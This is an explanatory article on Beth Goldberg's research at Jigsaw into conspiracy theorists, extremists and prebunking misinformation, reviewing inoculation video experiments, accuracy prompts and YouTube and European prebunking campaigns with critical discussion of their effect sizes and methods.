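# Beth Goldberg on prebunking misinformation and the ethics of AI assistants

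## Goldberg's work at Jigsaw and what interviews with conspiracy theorists and extremists showed

Beth Goldberg leads research at Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies online harms and builds tools to counter them. Stanford University gives her title as Head of Research & Design, while the Copenhagen Democracy Summit, where she spoke in 2025, listed her as Head of Research & Development. She also teaches about manipulation and AI at Yale's Jackson School of Global Affairs. Her best-known work is on prebunking, or warning people about misleading claims or tactics and refuting them before people encounter them. She co-authored a 2022 study of short prebunking videos on YouTube and the misinformation chapter of a 2024 Google DeepMind paper on AI assistants.

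Before joining Jigsaw, Goldberg worked on democracy and human rights. According to Humanity in Action, a network whose fellowship she held, her first full-time job was at Namati, a legal-rights organisation, where she supported local advocates in nine emerging democracies. She then went to Liberia to work with the US aid agency USAID and the non-profit Accountability Lab on civic participation and internet access. At Yale she earned a master's degree in global affairs and an MBA, and researched how technology companies came to govern speech. She also worked at Freedom House, a democracy organisation, where she managed US State Department programmes on digital security and journalism under authoritarian governments.

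Jigsaw began in 2010 as Google Ideas and was renamed in 2016. An apparently older profile of Goldberg from the Budapest Forum lists the unit's concerns as censorship, digital attacks, violent extremism and harassment. By 2025, the Copenhagen summit described her team as applying AI to improve democratic debate. Jigsaw is closing Perspective, its tool for scoring how toxic a comment is, after 2026. Most of the fieldwork below dates from the earlier period, when extremism and conspiracy theories were the main concern.

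### Correcting afterwards and warning beforehand

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads to cause harm, for example in a coordinated influence campaign. Debunking means correcting either kind once it is out, but a false claim can keep influencing people who have read the correction, and a careful correction takes far more work than making the claim did.

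Corrections can still work. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) studied false claims of voter fraud in the United States and Brazil and found that both methods raised confidence in elections. But their corrections came from credible sources speaking against their own interest, and a fact-checker cannot always find such a source.

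The case for acting earlier rests on inoculation theory, which the social psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961. Some American prisoners in the Korean War had chosen to stay with their captors, and McGuire wanted to know how people could become harder to persuade. He modelled his method on vaccination. An inoculating message first warns people that someone will try to change their minds. It then presents a weakened version of the argument and refutes it, so that people have practised the defence before they face the real argument. McGuire's early experiments used truisms, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, which people accept but have never had to defend. Later researchers moved on to contested subjects such as climate change.

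McGuire and others also found that the resistance extended to arguments the message had never mentioned, which matters for designing prebunks. Issue-based inoculation rebuts a particular claim in advance, such as that officials will throw away postal votes, so its designers must know which claim is coming. Technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognize a manipulation tactic, such as scapegoating, so if it works, one lesson also covers claims that nobody has made yet.

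An accuracy prompt is a lighter remedy, a short reminder to consider whether something is true before believing or sharing it. Researchers often judge all these remedies by discernment, the difference between how people rate good items and bad ones (true against false, or neutral against manipulative). Suppose someone rates true headlines 5 out of 7 for accuracy and false headlines 3, which gives a discernment of 2. If a lesson makes that person suspicious of everything, and the ratings drop to 4 and 2, discernment is still 2. The person believes fewer falsehoods but is no better at telling them from the truth.

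### Conspiracy theorists in Britain and America

Much of Jigsaw's research on these subjects started with long conversations. A researcher who spends an afternoon in someone's home can learn what the person gets out of a belief, where they look things up and how they came to trust one source over another. But the researcher can't tell from that visit how many other people are similar, or whether a remedy works, since there is no comparison group that went without it.

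*Fighting Conspiracy Theories Online at Scale* (Park, Zax and Goldberg, 2020) describes a project that Jigsaw and the consultancy ReD Associates ran in 2019. Five researchers interviewed 42 conspiracy theorists across the United States and the United Kingdom. Google wanted to know whether some theories were dangerous and others harmless, so that it could penalise only the dangerous ones. The team therefore recruited believers in two theories it considered harmful: that mass shootings are staged, and that immigration is a plot to eliminate white people. For comparison, it also recruited believers in supposedly harmless theories, such as that the earth is flat or that aircraft spray the public with chemicals ("chemtrails").

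The researchers approached potential interviewees on Twitter, through screening surveys and through friends of friends. They spoke of "alternative narratives" because the term "conspiracy theory" would have put people off. They also chose people who did a lot of research and could talk about it at length, so the sample leans towards the more committed.

Park and colleagues turned from sorting conspiracy theories to classifying theorists after meeting a woman they call Jennifer in a remote town in Montana. She had grown up off the grid and had no internet at home, but her boyfriend, whom she had met on a dating site, sent her thumb drives full of conspiracy videos. By the time the researchers met her, she believed that the earth was flat, that the Holocaust had not happened and that a cabal, which she thought was probably Jewish, was hiding the truth. She said that she would attack one of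 its members if she had the chance, and that this would be self-defence. The researchers had expected flat-earth belief to be the harmless control. They concluded that the theory itself mattered less than how much of a person's life the conspiratorial worldview had taken over.

They thought debunking would not help someone like Jennifer. She dismissed any mainstream source as part of the lie, and her conspiracy beliefs helped her make emotional sense of a world in which she felt alone. The beliefs had also become the basis of her social life, since she and her boyfriend hosted a weekly conspiracy meetup.

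Lois, who lived near San Diego, was at the other end of the range. Her brother had told her about chemtrails in 2015. She looked on NASA's website, found nothing that addressed the claim, and then found a video in which pilots and self-described experts said it was true. She shared the video on Facebook and wrote to her senator. Google had since changed its search results to favour authoritative material, so a researcher asked her to spend a week looking into the question again. Afterwards she said she was 80 to 90 per cent sure that chemtrails did not exist.

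Park and colleagues inferred from this that platforms could do at scale what Mick West does in patient exchanges with one person at a time. West is a retired game programmer who debunks conspiracy theories. Lois's case is weak evidence for that inference, because she had already largely lost interest in chemtrails, a researcher had prompted the search, and she reported the result to the people who had asked for it. The two cases are better evidence for a narrower point, that facts are more likely to persuade people who have only just encountered a theory.

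The team presented its findings to staff at Jigsaw, Google and YouTube in December 2019, shortly before the pandemic filled YouTube with false claims about the coronavirus. The team is careful not to credit YouTube's later removals to its study. In the summer of 2020, it interviewed about half of the original participants and some new ones about Covid-19, and this time Google and YouTube policy staff joined the video calls. One staff member hoped to understand such users better than an article would allow.

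Jigsaw later devoted an issue of *The Current*, its online magazine, to conspiracy theories. The interviews could not show how many people believe such theories, but Fast Company Middle East quotes Jigsaw's researchers as saying that overall belief in them in the United States has changed little, if at all, in 65 years. Whatever effect the internet had on Jennifer, it does not seem to have made Americans as a whole more conspiratorial.

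### Former white supremacists and the return of banned groups

For an earlier issue of the magazine, Jigsaw interviewed 35 former violent white supremacists about their time in the movement and why they left, Communication Arts reports. Goldberg's work on the wider project included infiltrating white supremacist networks in the United States, according to Humanity in Action's *Inside the white supremacist global network*.

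Jigsaw's *The Violent White Supremacy Issue* treats radicalisation as a social process that runs through loose networks across mainstream and fringe platforms, and argues against seeing attackers as "lone wolves". Former members repeatedly said they would have left sooner if they had known what a way out looked like or had someone to follow. Their testimony is useful, but it comes only from people who left and were looking back. Those who stayed might name other obstacles.

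Goldberg has also led studies of harassers and Islamists, according to Humanity in Action's profile of her, which gives no sample sizes or findings. Jigsaw began examining ISIS propaganda in 2014. That work produced the Redirect Method, which used Google's advertising system and YouTube to reach potential recruits and talk them out of joining.

Platforms can also remove a movement. The white supremacists in Jigsaw's account prepare for that by keeping spare channels on several services, and larger datasets suggest that other movements recover from bans too. *Challenges of Deplatforming Extremist Online Movements* covers about 12 million posts from some 1,500 hate communities on eight platforms, which a machine-learning classifier sorted by movement. When mainstream platforms banned QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and the Boogaloo movement, whose members had joined armed protests against Covid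 lockdowns, the bans worked very well at first, but both movements then found ways to bring their content back. Goldberg (2023) shared press coverage of the same pattern among Boogaloo groups on Facebook, calling it a "boomerang" and the work "our new research".

Counting posts can reveal patterns that no interviewee could notice. *Offline events and online hate* (Lupu, Sear and colleagues, 2023), which Goldberg co-authored, used machine learning to track seven types of hate speech across six platforms. Protests and elections often preceded rises in types of hate speech that had little apparent connection with the event. The method shows when hate speech rises, but researchers would have to ask people to find out why.

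### People who make misinformation and people who scroll past it

The anthropologist Amelia Hassoun led two studies that moved away from extremists. *Sowing 'Seeds of Doubt'* (2023) draws on ethnographic research, conducted before, during and after a major election, with 31 people in Brazil and the United States who made or consumed election and medical misinformation. It focuses on "micro-influencers", people who work on a small scale and post to closed groups where members already feel safe and inclined to trust. They publish many short, repetitive posts, address their followers' emotional and social needs, and gradually come to be seen as unofficial experts. They also prefer "gray area" content to claims that experts have shown to be false, partly because moderators find it harder to act on.

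That last habit makes it harder to rebut claims one at a time, because a post that only insinuates gives a fact-checker little to refute. A lesson about the tactic might still apply, though.

In the spring of 2022, Hassoun, Beacock and colleagues, again including Goldberg, studied 35 Americans aged 13 to 24 (*Practicing Information Sensibility*, 2023). The study classed 16 of them as users of "alternative" media, a category built around sites such as 4chan and Gab. The researchers interviewed participants mostly in pairs with a friend, sibling or partner, had them keep a digital diary for a week, and then interviewed each one alone. They had set out to ask how well young people check facts and spot fallacies, but found that these questions did not cover most of what they observed.

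The participants mostly ran into information while scrolling rather than searching for it. When they evaluated it, they wanted to know what people like them thought of it and whether they would look foolish for repeating it. Many read the comments to find out what their peers had accepted. Some adopted the opinions of a trusted go-to source, or gathered a few facts and moved on. One teenager thought that if lots of people share something, there must be a reason. The researchers call this "information sensibility", a socially informed sense of what information is worth, in which accuracy is only one consideration.

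The researchers also tried three remedies on the participants: accuracy prompts on a search engine, short tips on TikTok, and longer videos explaining how to judge information. Many found the material patronising and thought it would suit grandparents or younger children. One said a video was for someone "who doesn't understand information". These reactions suggest that a prebunk can put off its audience with its tone, though it would take an experiment to show whether the videos improved anyone's judgement.

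The most striking change of mind in the study came from finding a community rather than from better information. Kelly, a participant aged between 18 and 24, had been drifting into a neo-Nazi movement. Several people argued with Kelly online, which if anything hardened Kelly's opposition. One friend instead invited Kelly to play Dungeons & Dragons, and the players became the community Kelly had been looking for. This is one person's recollection, but it agrees with what the former white supremacists said about wanting someone they could follow out of the movement.

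### The step to inoculation

In a book excerpt published by CREST, a security research centre, the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden describes how inoculation became part of this work. His team travelled to New York to meet Goldberg, and together with the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky they began regular conversations with Google about inoculating people against extremism on social media. Goldberg wanted to apply the Cambridge team's theory on a very large scale through YouTube.

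The group moved towards studying manipulation techniques because persuaders on YouTube rarely rely on a headline that one can mark true or false. They talk, often at length, and manipulate through the way they argue. One technique Goldberg identified was the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. Van der Linden's example is an ISIS recruitment video aimed at Western Muslims, titled "There is no life without Jihad". A fact-checker can do little with that sentence, but a viewer who has learned to recognise a false dichotomy may notice that there are other ways to lead a meaningful life.

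Van der Linden traces the idea to these conversations and does not mention the interviews. The interviews still support it on timing, because Park and colleagues had concluded that facts reach people best near the start, and inoculation comes even earlier. They support it less well on motive, because Jennifer, Kelly and the former white supremacists had all found company or a purpose in their movements, and a short video about rhetoric offers neither. Such a video better suits people more like Lois, who come across a claim by chance and have little invested in it. Randomised experiments were needed to find out whether the lesson helps them, and the false dichotomy became one of the tactics in the videos that Goldberg and her co-authors tested.

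## Experiments on prebunking videos and accuracy prompts

The false dichotomy was one of five tactics that the Cambridge researchers and Jigsaw turned into short animated lessons. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested the videos. Each lasts about 90 seconds and covers a single tactic. Besides the false dichotomy, there are four:

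- Emotional language plays on fear, outrage or another strong feeling.
- Incoherence means making several arguments that cannot all be true.
- Scapegoating puts unwarranted blame on a person or group.
- An ad hominem attack targets the person who makes an argument and ignores the argument.

Every video follows McGuire's pattern of a warning and a refutation, and shows the tactic in a harmless example. The example of incoherence comes from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The team kept the examples funny, fictional and nonpolitical so that viewers would not get defensive or suspect a partisan motive.

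### What the videos taught

Goldberg and her co-authors ran six randomised experiments with 6,464 Americans, a little over a thousand in each. They recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and matched each sample to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. Half the participants watched one of the lessons, and the other half watched a video of similar length about freezer burn.

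Everyone then rated ten invented posts that looked like Twitter or Facebook posts. The researchers had written two versions of each post, one that used the tactic and a neutral one on the same subject, and showed each participant one version at random. One post used a false dichotomy, roughly that people are either part of the solution or part of the problem. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the post used the tactic, how confident they were in that judgment, whether the post was trustworthy and whether they would share it. For every question except confidence, the researchers scored discernment between the neutral and manipulative posts.

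They reported the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average person who saw the lesson outscored about 69 per cent of those who did not. At a d of 0.2 this falls to about 58 per cent, and at zero it is 50 per cent.

| Video | Recognising the tactic | Confidence | Trustworthiness | Sharing |
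|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.04* | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Ad hominem | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

*Cohen's d in studies 1 to 5. An asterisk marks an effect that was not statistically significant.*

Sixteen of the 20 predicted effects were significant. The videos improved recognition of the tactics most (d = 0.28 to 0.68) and had much smaller effects on what people said they would share (d = 0.10 to 0.22). All four non-significant effects came from the incoherence and scapegoating videos. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest that people could already spot those two tactics fairly well, which left less to teach. That explanation fits scapegoating better than incoherence, since the incoherence video produced the second-largest gain in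 recognition.

Asking whether a post is manipulative might itself make people reluctant to share it. To test this, the team repeated the emotional-language experiment a year later in study 6 and varied the order of the questions. The order made no meaningful difference, and the effects were larger than before (0.67 for recognition, 0.44 for trustworthiness and 0.34 for sharing). The result only partly removes this concern, because participants answered the same questions about all ten posts and would have known after the first one what the researchers were interested in.

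The benefit did not vary consistently with people's politics, education or tendency to believe in conspiracies. But a paid survey panel probably contains few people as committed to conspiracy theories as Jennifer, the woman in Montana who watched mostly conspiracy videos.

### Spotting a tactic and knowing what is true

People who learn to recognise emotional language may still not know whether to believe a post, because true stories can be horrifying and lies can be told in a flat tone. The 2022 experiments could not show whether the videos help people judge what is true, because the manipulative posts did not have to be false. Gordon Pennycook, a Cornell psychologist who studies reasoning, makes this objection in Cornell Chronicle's *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a 'prebunking' technique*. If the emotional posts in someone's feed are mostly true, teaching that person to distrust emotion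 could leave them worse informed.

Another worry is that the lessons make people suspicious of everything. Discernment scores, which compare belief in true and false headlines, are meant to detect this. Suppose that after a lesson, belief in true headlines falls from 70 to 60 per cent and belief in false ones from 40 to 30. A researcher who looked only at the false headlines would report a success, although the gap between the two is still 30 points.

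Signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, keeps these two changes apart. The theory assumes that every headline strikes a reader as more or less true, and that the reader believes it if that impression passes some threshold. Discrimination is how far apart true and false headlines lie on this scale of impressions. Response bias is the reader's general tendency to answer "true" or "false", and a higher threshold means fewer headlines of either kind get through. One measure of discrimination is d′ (not the same thing as Cohen's d):

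d′ = z(share of true headlines believed) − z(share of false headlines believed)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve. In the example, d′ is 0.78 both before the lesson (0.524 + 0.253) and after it (0.253 + 0.524), so only the threshold has moved.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) used this approach to reanalyse five earlier papers. Those papers tested two online games, not the Jigsaw videos. In *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes posing as a fake-news producer and trying to win followers. *Go Viral!* is a similar five-minute game about Covid-19.

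Because d′ assumes particular shapes for the two distributions, they measured discrimination by the area under a curve that plots the rate of correct "true" answers against the rate of mistaken ones. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In one experiment, the area rose from 0.73 to 0.75 after 96 people played *Bad News*, a change that could easily be due to chance. The same players became clearly more inclined to call any item false, with an effect size of d = 0.47.

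The largest dataset, with more than 13,500 players, did show better discrimination, but the gain (d = 0.17) was less than half the size of the shift towards suspicion (0.40), and there was no control group. In a *Go Viral!* experiment that had one, discrimination improved by 0.59 among players and by 0.46 in the control group, so most of the gain probably didn't come from the game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham worry about the suspicion because rejecting a truth can do more damage than accepting a falsehood. They compare refusing a vaccine that works with believing that 5G masts cause Covid.

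This criticism applies less to the 2022 video experiments. They included neutral posts as well as manipulative ones, and the score was the difference between the ratings of the two, so a viewer who rated every post lower by the same amount would not have scored better.

Supporters of inoculation have since responded with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Van der Linden and Lewandowsky, who worked on the 2022 videos, co-wrote it.

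In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford calls this a clear but not decisive signal. All 33 experiments come from the same extended research group, and if their false items were unrealistically easy to spot, more experiments of the same kind would not help. Stafford also points to an independent 2024 experiment by Hoes and colleagues, which found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false information. *Re-examining the bad news game*, published in December 2025, tested the game with Indian headlines and again found no evidence that it improved this ability.

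An older meta-analysis is little help in deciding between them. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023) pooled 42 studies and favoured inoculation. But *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (2025) found that the meta-analysis had drawn six sets of data from the wrong experimental groups and used implausible sample sizes for three studies.

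On balance, the 33-experiment analysis is evidence against the view that inoculation only spreads distrust. It is a weaker answer to Pennycook's objection, because "unreliable" in experiments like those of 2022 presumably means manipulative, and a manipulative post can be true.

### Adding a reminder about accuracy

Goldberg and Lewandowsky joined Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues to test the objection directly in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024), which reports five experiments with 7,286 online participants. The researchers used a video about emotional manipulation and headlines based on real true and false content, and they varied whether each headline was emotionally manipulative. Because both true and false headlines could be manipulative, participants could not tell them apart just by spotting the manipulation.

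The video again helped people identify emotional manipulation, but it did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. When the researchers combined the video with an accuracy prompt, truth discernment did improve, because people believed more of the true headlines. In the earlier example, this would be like belief in true headlines rising from 70 to 75 per cent while belief in false ones stayed at 40. If people had become more suspicious in general, they would have believed fewer of the true headlines.

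An accuracy prompt on its own did not improve truth discernment either, which is surprising given how well such prompts had done before. They are based on the idea that people often share falsehoods because they are not thinking about truth. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes a test in which participants who first rate the accuracy of one politically neutral headline become more discerning about which political or Covid headlines they would share. If people mostly shared falsehoods knowingly, being reminded of accuracy should make no difference.

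*Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online* (2021) turned this into a set of prompts for platforms to use. Goldberg was not an author, but the toolkit is part of the background to the 2024 collaboration. Pennycook and Rand then pooled 20 American experiments in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread* (2022) and found that various prompts made people less willing to share false headlines. In the eight experiments with attention checks, the prompts had no significant effect on the least attentive third of participants, who failed most of the checks.

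All of those results concern sharing, whereas the 2024 experiments measured belief. That may explain why the accuracy prompt had no effect on its own, because asking participants to judge a headline's accuracy already makes them think about accuracy.

Pennycook said in the Cornell Chronicle interview that the accuracy prompt helped when combined with the video because the video alone teaches people to notice emotion without telling them what to do with that information. The combined version adds a little footage around the lesson, starting with a reminder to watch out for falsehoods and try to believe what is true. Viewers then treat the lesson about emotion as a way to judge truth.

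This is plausible but incomplete. The change was in people's belief in true headlines, whereas people who used the lesson in that way might be expected to reject more false ones.

This result qualifies the earlier study that made Goldberg's work on prebunking well known, which she also co-authored. As in that study, the video taught people to recognise the tactic, but this was not enough to make their beliefs more accurate. Anyone running such a campaign can easily fix this by adding the extra footage.

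### Using the lesson without a prompt from a researcher

In most of these experiments, researchers ask participants about each post in turn, which doesn't happen on a real social media site. Wang, Phillips and colleagues, including Pennycook, built a more realistic test for *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (2025). In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a mock feed and liked or shared posts as they normally would. Partway through, they saw either the emotional-language video or an unrelated one, and could not skip it.

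Two of the experiments used real tweets that software had scored for emotional tone. The video had no reliable effect on how long people looked at emotional tweets or whether they liked or shared them. But emotional tweets are not necessarily manipulative, which weakens this evidence against the video. Someone who understood its lesson might still share a moving true story.

The experiment with invented posts from the 2022 study is more worrying. When the feed mixed all five tactics, people who had seen the video shared emotionally manipulative posts about as much as everyone else. Sharing fell only when emotional language was the sole form of manipulation in the feed, with an effect of 0.16, close to the 0.21 in the original experiment. People seem able to apply the lesson when the material makes its relevance obvious, but much less able to when other things compete for their attention.

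### How long the lesson lasts

The experiments so far tested people straight after the lesson. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, again including Goldberg, followed people for about a month in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025). Their five experiments, with 11,759 Americans, compared a written message about climate change, the *Bad News* game and the emotional-language video.

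The written message, which rebutted one specific claim, had an effect of 0.74 at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. The game's effect fell from 0.78 to 0.24 after nine days and was no longer statistically significant. Many participants had dropped out by then, so the experiment could have missed a small lasting effect.

The researchers used a shortened version of the video, which worked as well as the full one in one experiment. Across three experiments, it improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones by 0.30 immediately afterwards. In the last of these, with 2,220 people, the effect was still 0.23 after 29 days among those who had received no reminder. The paper's discussion section describes the video's effect as losing significance within two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with that result, although the abstract gives the duration as a month.

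Other participants in that experiment watched a second video after nine days. On day 29, the effect was 0.25 for those who saw the original again and 0.26 for those who saw a video that only repeated the warning about misinformation. Neither effect was much larger than with no reminder. The effect was 0.44 for those who saw a video that reviewed how to spot emotional language, without the warning.

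In McGuire's theory, the warning is important because it motivates people to defend themselves. Here the repeated warning had no measurable effect on motivation, and how much of the lesson people remembered best predicted how long the benefit lasted. A platform that wants the effect to last would probably do better to remind people how the tactic works than to warn them again that someone may be using it.

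## Prebunking on YouTube and in public campaigns

The last study in the 2022 paper tested whether lessons about manipulation still worked on YouTube, where users have come to watch something else and many skip the ads. In the laboratory, Roozenbeek, Goldberg and their colleagues had paid people to watch. For the YouTube study, they took the videos on emotional language and false dichotomies, which had done well in the laboratory, and ran them as ads for 15 days. Each ad played before whatever video the viewer had picked. The ads targeted English-speaking American adults who had recently watched at least one video about politics or news.

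### The YouTube experiment

The ads appeared to about 5.4 million people, but only 967,347 views lasted 30 seconds or more, so more than four in five people probably skipped the ad or left. Within 24 hours, a random 30 per cent of those who had watched that long saw a test question. It came through a brand lift survey, a one-question survey that an advertising platform shows to people who saw an ad and to a comparison group who did not. Respondents read an invented headline and chose from four possible answers which manipulation technique, if any, it contained. Each video had three headlines, and each person saw only one.

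The researchers collected 11,432 answers from people who had watched one of the two video ads and 11,200 from similar users who had seen neither. Viewers answered a median of 18.4 hours after watching. They recognised the technique about 5 per cent more often than the comparison group.

The paper also reports this gain as Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

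Here p₁ is the share of viewers who answered correctly and p₂ is the share of the comparison group who did. The result was h = 0.09. If 50 per cent of the comparison group answered correctly, about 54.5 per cent of viewers would have done so. The formula gives more weight to changes near 0 and 100 per cent, so if 10 per cent of the comparison group answered correctly, the same h would mean that only about 12.9 per cent of viewers did.

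Before the study, the researchers registered 0.10 as the smallest effect of interest, and the combined effect fell just short of it. The false-dichotomy video passed the threshold on its own (0.13), while the emotional-language video fell well short (0.05). Among individual headlines, the largest gain (0.21) was for one that presented better schools and less street crime as alternatives. The emotional-language video had no detectable effect on responses to a headline about an airline's heartwarming gesture, perhaps because the video focuses on anger, fear and disgust.

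Each view of at least 30 seconds cost about $0.05. If a video raised the share of correct answers by five percentage points among everyone who watched, 20 views would produce one extra correct answer, at a cost of $1. If half of viewers would have answered correctly without the video, each extra correct answer would cost about $0.77 for the false-dichotomy video and $2 for the one on emotional language. These costs are low, but they are for one more correct answer to a single question about a day later.

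The comparison could also be biased. Everyone in the treated group had let an ad about manipulation run for half a minute, whereas the comparison group included people who would have skipped it. Those who let it run might have done better on the question anyway if they were more patient or more interested in the subject. If many of them had stopped paying attention, the study would understate the lesson's effect on people who watch it. Matching the groups by demographics does not solve this. A better design would show the comparison group an unrelated ad and question only the people who sat through it. Only about 4 per cent of the viewers who saw the question chose to answer it, which could also bias the results.

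Every headline contained a manipulation technique, whereas some of the laboratory posts did not. A viewer who had started to see false dichotomies everywhere would therefore score as well as one who could correctly identify them. The researchers also could not find out whether viewers went on to watch or share manipulative material less often, because YouTube does not publish that kind of data.

### Campaigns in Europe and Indonesia

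Jigsaw was already planning a much larger campaign when the paper came out in August 2022. The campaign covered Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, which had taken in large numbers of Ukrainian refugees. Goldberg explained the reasoning in the University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation*, saying that tactics and narratives can be predicted because manipulators reuse them.

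Jigsaw's *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe* describes six videos about two narratives that had begun to spread online. One blamed refugees for the rising cost of living, and the other portrayed them as violent. The videos used a current political issue to teach viewers to recognise scapegoating and fearmongering, whereas the 2022 lessons had avoided such issues. Jigsaw consulted more than a dozen organisations, including charities, universities, fact-checkers and government bodies. In two weeks, the ads reached nearly a quarter of Poles and a third of Czechs and Slovaks.

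Klepper (2023), in *Google's now will be 'prebunking' online misinformation*, puts the total at 38 million views and compares this with more than half the population of the three countries. But one person can account for several views. Google found that viewers were better at identifying the techniques. The effect was strongest in Poland, while Slovakia showed little or no effect, possibly because Google had dubbed the videos into Slovak instead of making them for a Slovak audience.

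Google next ran a campaign in Germany with Moonshot, an organisation that tries to reduce online harms. According to Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*, the campaign ran from June to August 2023 and targeted Germans aged 18 to 55. It covered fearmongering, whataboutism (deflecting a criticism by pointing to someone else's faults) and decontextualisation (taking something out of context to mislead). As an example of decontextualisation, Klepper describes people sharing footage of the 2020 Beirut explosion after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, as if the earthquake had caused the explosion. This time the campaigners avoided the war in Ukraine, energy and Covid because they feared these topics would deepen social divisions.

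In November and December 2023, the same partners ran a campaign for people aged 18 to 34 in Java before Indonesia's presidential election. Local influencers presented the lessons as a game show about decontextualisation, emotional manipulation and discrediting (misleading attacks on someone's reputation). Moonshot's summaries of the German and Indonesian campaigns don't include reach figures or separate survey results, but Moonshot reports that all the videos it developed with Google and Jigsaw made people better at detecting manipulation. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* describes the same partners' campaign across that country, where disinformation exploits people's weariness with the war.

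The largest campaign took place around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. For five weeks, Moonshot, Google and Jigsaw ran animated videos on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in which a detective spots scapegoating, decontextualisation and discrediting in everyday scenes. The videos were available in 27 languages and did not mention elections. Most of the paid advertising ran in France, Germany, Italy, Belgium and Poland, and it targeted people aged 45 and over. The partners included the news agency AFP, the Polish fact-checker Demagog and BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity.

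### People reached and people helped

Moonshot reports that the European campaign reached more than 120 million people and that at least 1.5 million of them became better at recognising manipulation. The second figure is an estimate and amounts to about one in 80 of the people reached.

The estimate comes from YouTube surveys of about 305,000 people in four countries. On average, viewers recognised the tactics 1.53 per cent more often than people who had not seen the videos. Moonshot multiplied each video's gain, or "lift", by its reach. In its example, a lift of 2.1 per cent among a million viewers means that 21,000 people have become more resilient. But the survey asked each person one question within 48 hours, so "resilient" here means correctly answering a question they would otherwise have got wrong.

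Even the 120 million may be too high. Moonshot's appendix lists each video's reach in each country, and the entries for the five main countries add up to almost exactly that number. If the total was calculated by adding those entries, anyone who saw two of the videos was counted twice.

*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same videos on nearly 20,000 people aged 45 and over, about three months after the elections. Only about 3 per cent of those shown one remembered seeing it or another from the campaign before, although most participants lived in the countries where the ads had mainly run. Few people seem to have noticed the campaign enough to remember it, though people can retain an ad's lesson after forgetting the ad.

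The 50-second versions made people slightly better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones (d = 0.08 to 0.12). People's ratings of how manipulative the neutral posts were did not change, which suggests that the videos had not made them suspicious of everything. However, when the researchers analysed each country separately, the improvement appeared in only five of the 12.

Another task asked participants to name the tactic in each post or choose "None of the above". After every video, people recognised the tactic more often in manipulative posts but also found one more often in neutral posts. Biddlestone and colleagues calculate "technique discernment" by subtracting accuracy on neutral posts from accuracy on manipulative ones. Someone who sees scapegoating everywhere would score well on that measure, so the reported gains of 0.14 to 0.38 partly reflect general suspicion. The separate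 results for each type of post are more informative. The long scapegoating video improved accuracy on manipulative posts by 0.36 and reduced it on neutral posts by 0.20, which probably leaves a real benefit. For the 20-second version, the gain of 0.21 and the loss of 0.19 almost cancelled out.

Moonshot divided the laboratory gains from this experiment by six to allow for the usual gap between laboratory and field results, a ratio it took from earlier research, including the 2022 study. This gave an average lift of 1.61 per cent, close to the 1.53 per cent on YouTube, so Moonshot treats the experiment as support for the live results. The match is weak confirmation, because a different divisor would have given a different figure.

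### Planning a campaign

Jigsaw, the University of Cambridge and BBC Media Action drew on their experience to write *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation* for organisations that want to run their own campaigns. Planners have to choose a topic or technique, an audience, a format and a way to measure the result.

- **Topic or technique.** A lesson about a live subject such as refugees may annoy people who have already taken sides, whereas one about a technique can run in many countries at once. For the European campaign, Moonshot interviewed 12 experts and analysed election misinformation before settling on three tactics.
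- **Audience.** The guide advises reaching people before they meet the misinformation, though prebunking can still help those who have seen it and remain unpersuaded. The European campaign chose older people because they vote more, tend to have weaker digital skills and are hard to reach through schools.
- **Format.** Animation is easy to translate, and a 20-second video can run as an ad that viewers cannot skip, but the longer videos taught more in the laboratory. Moonshot says that local live-action and influencer-led videos have had more impact in some places, at greater cost, but gives no figures for the comparison.
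- **Measurement.** The planner needs a comparison group and a question that tests the lesson. The YouTube experiment shows why it would help to include neutral headlines, and to give the comparison group an unrelated ad.

### Later trials on Twitter and Instagram

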